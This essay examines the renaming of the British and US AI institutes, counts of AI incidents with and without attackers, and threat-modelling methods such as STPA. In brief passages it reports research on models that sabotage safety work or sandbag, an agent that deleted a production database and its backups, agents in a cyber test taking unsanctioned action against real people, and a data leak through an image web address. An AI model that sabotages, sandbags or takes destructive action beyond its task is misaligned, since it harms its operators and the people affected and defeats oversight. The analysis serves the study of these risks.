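When Britain set up its institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and announces a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the press release. In it, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair,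 maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He kept in scope one kind of harm that involves no human attacker, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". The British government therefore used "security" differently from the specialists. It kept risks that could threaten the country, whether or not anyone intended them, and dropped some that mostly affect individuals or groups.

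The US change began with a complaint about regulation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick objected that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but he also promised that AI systems would meet national security standards. The new name contained neither "safety" nor "security", though the center's tasks were largely about security. The task list focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and did not mention bias.

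Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie published the opposite view in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to the order (printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*), the old term no longer conveys all that the technology can do. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".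 According to Hindustan Times, the change was also meant to improve the technology's image at a time of public hostility to data centres and job losses, though the order does not mention this.

The order defines super intelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is roughly any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Agencies may leave older regulations and contracts as they are, and statutes keep their own wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

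Developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, which can be confused with the order's meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would seem to cover spam filters. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and federal agencies are inconsistent. Half of the 12 projects in one Department of Energy announcement about super intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

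This terminology is mostly an inconvenience for people writing threat models. A search for "AI" may miss a federal document about "SI agents", even though the document also covers ordinary AI office assistants. But a manager who sees "super intelligence" in a title may reasonably conclude that the guidance doesn't apply to them.

### What the British institute did before and after

The British institute, which has called itself AISI under both names, listed the subjects of its evaluations in November 2024, three months before its name changed. Readers can compare that list with AISI's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025.

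| Evaluations, November 2024 | Agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Dual-use science |
| What autonomous agents can do | Autonomous systems |
| Impacts on society | Societal resilience; human influence |
| Safeguards | No separate risk area, but a safeguards team remains |
| Not listed | Criminal misuse |

Criminal misuse is the only clear addition, and no subject was removed. Hogarth's claim about the institute's original focus therefore seems mostly fair, although "impacts on society" is so broad that it could have covered bias in 2024 but not in 2025.

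AISI's blog lists 25 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026, an increase from about two a month to three and a half. Judging by titles and summaries, roughly a quarter of the later posts are mainly about models that might act against their operators' wishes, compared with one or two of the earlier 25. These later posts cover tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a software library for experiments in controlling AI, and an attempt to detect models that deliberately underperform. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting models to behave as people intend.

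Most specialists would call this work safety research. According to AISI, its alignment team aims to reduce "risks to safety and security" from systems outside human control, a description that uses both terms. The institute has also studied questions that don't require an attacker: whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter, and how much AI speeds up office work.

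No title or summary from either period mentions bias. This is only rough evidence, because a post about evaluations in general could describe tests for bias, and the blog does not cover all of the institute's work. Still, there is little sign that the renaming ended a published line of research on bias. The promise not to work on bias may have mattered more for research the institute might otherwise have started later.

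*Position* (2026) argues that the British and US renamings, and the change of theme at international summits from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", each had their own cause but together moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before a model's release. That may be true of how governments talk about AI, but the British institute has published more on such risks since its renaming.

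The new name is unlikely to be the reason, because models began to act as agents over the same period, which gave evaluators more to study. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Any institute would have had to investigate that, whatever its name.

### Names and policies in Washington

A change of name is hard to study because ministers usually announce a new policy at the same time. The change from CAISI to CAISSI comes closest to a change of name alone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". By the day after the order, NIST, which houses the center, had also put the new term on its general page on the technology, *Super intelligence*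 (2017), although the page's menu still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

The US institute's renaming in June 2025, by contrast, came with new instructions to assess "adversary" AI systems, look for back doors in them and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. The center's publications have since moved in that direction. In late 2024 the US and British institutes published joint tests of two American models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evaluated models named in NIST's recent news and on the center's own page are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, in another joint test with the British institute, Kimi K3.

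CAISI still tests American models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had renegotiated earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI plan. The renegotiation resulted from policy, and the center could have done it under its old name.

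The center has recently told the public less about the results of its model tests, though it still explains how to test models. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely models performed, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The article overstates the change when it says that the center no longer publishes its research. The center issued guidance in October on AI agents that exceed their instructions, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments in November on a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

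Neither renaming explains well why the reports stopped, because they stopped about a year after "safety" was removed from the name and before "super intelligence" was added. Trouble within the center seems a likelier cause. The Associated Press reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior officials to report to the president's science and cyber advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

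The consortium dropped the word "safety" from its name but kept some of the work that Britain ruled out. One of its six task groups covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Britain has since made its institute part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, without renaming it again.

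A name could still have slower effects, such as on who applies to work at an institute or which complaints people think of sending there. Nobody seems to have measured these effects.

### What security language gains

The best practical argument for presenting the work as security is that it can help the institutes get access to sensitive models and information. Developers often give the US center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the latest agreements allow testing in classified settings. Companies have good reason to give such models only to people who are used to keeping secrets. The British institute works with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office, which know things about weapons and crime that an academic laboratory could not easily find out.

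Security also offers established methods. In September 2025 the British institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the usual way of reporting software flaws could work for the safeguards on AI models. The institute uses methods from safety engineering too. Its agenda adapts fault tree analysis, a technique from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, to map the risks from autonomous systems. An analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the assistant sending out a contract, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. These might include a hostile email or confusion between two clients with similar names, whereas a kill chain would include only the email.

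The evidence that the word "security" attracts money is much weaker. The Associated Press puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that some people expect closer ties with the White House to bring it more money. Such an increase would be due to those ties and not to the word "security", which has never been in the center's name.

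### What it may leave out

Critics in Britain worried most about harms that no enemy causes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who voiced concern in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change took civil society's concerns out of scope, leaving the people affected with fewer ways to challenge what AI does to them.

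Kyle answered that the work continues elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias, and his department's work on AI assurance. These may be worthwhile, but neither is an obvious substitute for a team that can examine leading models before release. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to sort job applications, and the underlying model gives lower ratings to candidates from one ethnic group. The institute may have tested that model thoroughly for help with cyberattacks without anyone there being asked to look for the bias.

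In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The British agenda leaves out its work on dual-use science. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing every test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon would be reckless, but that reason does not apply to a test of whether an assistant misreads contracts.

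Yet Britain's institute, which has "security" in its name, has been more open than its US counterpart. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, despite its criticism, rates the British institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes evaluations and shares its testing software. The US consortium disclosed little about its work even when it was still called a safety consortium. FedScoop found that NIST had shared no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

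## Incidents without an attacker

The critics of the renamed institutes worried about harms that no attacker causes, and most recorded AI failures seem to be of this kind. In 2021 In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, worked with the law firm BNH.AI to analyse 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. Brennen (2026) reports their main result in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, which is that 95% of the incidents were unintentional, meaning that they involved no attacker.

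A catalogue of attacks would therefore have applied to roughly eight of the 169. Brennen's examples of unintentional failure include discrimination, user error and data drift, in which real-world data gradually becomes less like the data a model was trained on.

### Counts since 2021

Later counts give a lower share. Several use the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses that began in November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) classified a random sample of 200 of its incidents by cause. The most common cause by far was AI failure, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased output. In 48 incidents someone intended harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary AI system or built one for the purpose.

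The AI Incident Database also publishes automatic classifications of its incidents by intent. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of the security company Cyera searched that database and other sources for incidents that affected businesses.

| Count | Incidents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel, 2021 | 169 reported in the media | 95% involved no attacker |
| Hoffmann, 2025 | 200 chosen at random | 89 linked to AI failure, and most unintentional |
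| AI Incident Database, automatic labels | 988 | 560 unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%), 12 other |
| Halamish and Tokarev, 2026 | 344 that affected businesses | In 188 (55%), an AI system did damage with no attacker |

The fall from 95% to 57% mostly reflects how people now use AI. Brennen's examples of intentional incidents are all attacks on an AI system, such as data poisoning and model extraction. The newer labels also count as intentional any case where someone uses a working AI system to harm someone else. Of the database's 988 incidents, 193 are classed as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 76 come under privacy and security, the heading that covers attacks on AI systems, and some of those are accidental leaks. Attacks on AI systems may therefore still make up less than a tenth of the total, although some jailbreaks probably appear under other headings.

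In MIT's tracker, which uses automatic labels of this kind, the share of incidents labelled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, voices and video now account for about half of reported incidents. A fraudster who clones a relative's voice is an attacker, but the victim has no AI system to defend. In NIST's terms, the AI is the subject of such an incident, whereas ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems, in which the AI is the object.

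A language model assigns the labels, and it can misread a report. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On the three questions about cause, every model agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and one of the questions, whether the harm came before or after the system's release, is easy to get right because 97% of the database's incidents came after release.

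Halamish and Tokarev's count is the most relevant to AI agents. They found only 27 cases of damage without an attacker from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December as companies adopted coding agents. In April 2026 an agent doing a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the production database and then its backups within seconds. Halamish and Tokarev don't say how many of the 156 other incidents were attacks, so their figures don't give a ratio of accidents to attacks.

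### What the news leaves out

All four counts depend largely on incidents that somebody made public. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. It also misses harms that build up without a distinct event, such as students learning less because they rely on AI.

Attacks are easy to undercount because victims have reasons to keep quiet. A company whose assistant has leaked its suppliers' contracts may fear losing those suppliers, and may not want other attackers to learn what worked. In-Q-Tel's sample had about 20 unintentional incidents for every attack. If the true numbers were equal, an accident would have to be about 20 times as likely as an attack to reach the news. That could be true for quiet data thefts, but a company that emails a contract to the wrong client has much the same reason to say nothing.

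Other sources do little to fill the gap. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users report too few such incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at workshops held by the US center CAISI in 2025 complained that organisations share little information about incidents.

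Even a complete count would not show where to spend money, because it gives an offensive chatbot reply the same weight as an espionage campaign. Attackers can also repeat attacks that work. The counts are good evidence that accidents are common, but not that they cause most of the damage.

### An accounting agent in a loop

In a September 2026 report, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, described an accident involving an accounting agent. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

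On a monitoring screen, this incident would look like a denial-of-service attack. STRIDE covers it fairly well because a threat in STRIDE need not be malicious, and OWASP's "unbounded consumption" category also fits. The kill chain and ATLAS fit less well because nobody delivered anything, gained access or wanted the result.

Whether an incident has an attacker affects how to respond to an alert. Mandiant's earlier report, *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026), advises companies to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio between an AI system's input and output tokens, since they may indicate prompt injection or attempted denial of service. If the loop changed that ratio, such an alert could have caught the accounting agent. But an analyst who then searched the logs for hostile text would have found none, and blocking a sender would have achieved nothing. A loop is more likely to come from something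 like a tool that keeps returning an error, which the agent keeps trying to get past.

A cap on calls works whatever the cause. If the company had capped the agent at 500 calls an hour, the loop would have cost about $1,700. But the agent also took part in live transactions, so someone would have had to decide in advance what to do with a half-finished payment when the agent reached the cap. A team that thinks of the cap only as protection against attackers could easily overlook that question.

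### The attackers that researchers imagine

Attack vocabularies can also mislead when there is an attacker, if researchers assume unrealistic abilities. Several studies from before AI agents were common compared academic attacks with what companies had experienced.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. This could reveal incidents the media had missed. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Others described data breaches or hijacked computing power, or gave no specifics.

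Even the five were not all clear cases. In two, self-driving vehicles misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had meant it to happen. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. Grosse and colleagues concluded that participants often conflated safety with security. The distinction may also be unclear in the incidents themselves, since someone who sees only a wrong output often cannot tell whether anybody caused it deliberately.

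Many academic attacks on machine learning rely on gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to shift a model's output most effectively. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that criminals use gradients. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database that resulted from adversarial examples. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages they examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small group that they studied more closely, the phishers had used tricks known for decades.

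Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time. Researchers usually measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries sent to a model. That can mislead, because an attacker short of time might well prefer a method that needs more queries but can be ready sooner. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

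The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The researchers end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." News reports rarely explain how a criminal designed a web page, so finding no mention of gradients in a database of news reports is weak evidence that attackers don't compute them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient-based attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for what real attackers have done and adds no new cases.

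Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked a larger group of 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach in their systems. The assumptions behind each of the six attacks they studied held for at least some systems, but often for few. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data and three assumed more. Only 6.6% of practitioners said outsiders had access to their training data. Only 4.1% of systems gave outsiders what they would need for an evasion attack that uses the model's internals, while 34.6% allowed evasion that relies on inputs alone.

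The survey also asked how many queries outsiders could send. The middle column below shows how many queries published evasion attacks needed when the attacker could not see inside the model.

| Queries | Papers | Systems in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
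| No limit | – | about 16% |

Grosse and colleagues argue that research concentrates on attacks that need a moderate number of queries, while most real systems permit either very few or any number. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows any number. The criticism of poisoning research is stronger, although an attacker may still be able to plant data that a company later collects from a public website.

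These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 one deliberately excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that rent a model and connect it to their email. More recent evidence comes largely from consultants' work with clients, which is less systematic. In its March report, Mandiant describes a company whose leaders asked for protection against model theft and data poisoning. The company's application used another firm's model over the internet, so it had no model or training data to protect. Mandiant found that the actual weaknesses in such projects were more basic. In one project, developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where anyone with access to the computer might read or alter them.

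Nobody seems to know how typical that company is. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) points out that little is known about whether practitioners accept the newer threat-modelling methods or how much effort the methods take.

### Starting from the loss

Safety engineers have an alternative that does not begin with an attacker. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control. A team works through four steps:

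1. Name the losses the organisation will not accept, and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, showing what each person or program can tell another to do and what information comes back.
3. Take each of those actions and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Look for everything that could cause the unsafe action, including bad information, poor design, human error and sabotage.

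Analysts can use STPA to find problems in a system that works as intended. Hoffmann describes scheduling software at Starbucks that matched staff to predicted customer numbers, as the company wanted, but left employees with constantly changing shifts and unpredictable pay. An analyst who looked only for faults or intruders would have approved the software. Listing "staff cannot plan their lives" as an unacceptable loss would have led the analyst to the problem.

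For the AI office assistant, the company might list three losses: confidential information reaches someone not entitled to it, the company pays money it does not owe, and the company misses a legal deadline. STPA looks for four ways an action can be unsafe.

| Unsafe because | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The assistant leaves a supplier's notice of termination out of the daily summary |
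| It happens when it should not | The assistant sends a contract to the wrong client, or tells the employee that a contract requires 30 days' notice when it requires 90 |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant confirms an order before a manager has approved the price |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps requesting the same invoice and runs up a bill |

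The team then looks for causes. A contract might go to the wrong person because of a hidden instruction, two similar names, an out-of-date address or the assistant's own attempt to win a discount. The employee might also approve the message because the confirmation screen shows the client's name but not the address or the attached file. A team that thinks only about attackers has little reason to examine that screen. Ordinary software could check that a contract goes only to addresses on file for the parties to it. This check would stop the mix-up between clients, the attempt to win a discount and a hidden instruction from a stranger.

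STPA also finds the missing termination notice and the false answer about the notice period, neither of which needs an attacker. The false answer did not fit any STRIDE category well, but STPA treats it as an unsafe action that leads to a missed deadline.

An attacker-based method finds things that STPA would probably miss. In EchoLeak, company data leaked out in the web address of an image. A team drawing the assistant's controls would include "send a message", but might not think of "display an answer" as a way to send data out. Security specialists know to check for this because attackers and researchers have used that route before.

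Attackers can also make unlikely events coincide. A thief would change a client's address and then ask for that client's contract, though an analyst might judge it improbable that the address would be wrong in the same week as the request. STPA gives no probabilities, whereas a catalogue such as ATLAS at least records which techniques people have used in real attacks.

The methods work well together. William Young and Leveson have adapted STPA for security, and a team could use ATLAS in the fourth step as a list of deliberate causes. How much this combination would improve on STRIDE is unknown, and the usual tests would not measure it. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* tried three methods on a case from a small company and scored each by how many of the relevant threats on OWASP's list it covered. That test would give no credit for identifying the risk that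 the assistant might leave out a termination notice.

### What ordinary security already covers

Security specialists can reply that their work has always covered accidents as well as attacks. Availability is one of their basic aims, and an outage is a failure whatever its cause. Backups protect against an administrator's mistakes as well as against criminals, and logs record mistakes too. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires, which limits the damage any of them can do.

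Halamish and Tokarev's findings support this reply. To prevent damage by AI agents, they recommend requiring approval before any irreversible action, giving an agent no more authority than its user has, applying controls at the moment of action, limiting spending, and logging everything the agent does. A security manager would recognise all five. The reasoning is sound, although Cyera sells security products and its researchers might be expected to favour such remedies. If the agent at PocketOS had lacked permission to delete the backups, the company could have restored its database. Halamish and Tokarev believe these controls would have prevented most of the 344 incidents.

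The reply is weaker when an AI system makes a mistake in a task it is supposed to do. The office assistant needs access to a contract to answer a question about it, so least privilege cannot prevent a false answer. The log would accurately record that the assistant answered "30 days", but nobody would have a reason to check it until the deadline had passed.

Hoffmann describes a much more serious case, in which Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and calculated the wrong hours for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The people affected needed an effective way to challenge a decision, which a security team does not normally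 provide.

Human approval can fail too. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have raised doubts about its accuracy. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas based on those results. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much. An employee who approves the assistant's messages all day could easily come to trust it too much as well.

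Rao and colleagues say an AI system needs six kinds of monitoring after release, including monitoring of its security, whether it still works as intended, and how people use and understand its output. A company could therefore have excellent security but nobody responsible for checking whether its assistant's answers are right. For the office assistant, that job would suit someone who knows the contracts and can compare a sample of answers with the originals. If one answer in 50 is wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.
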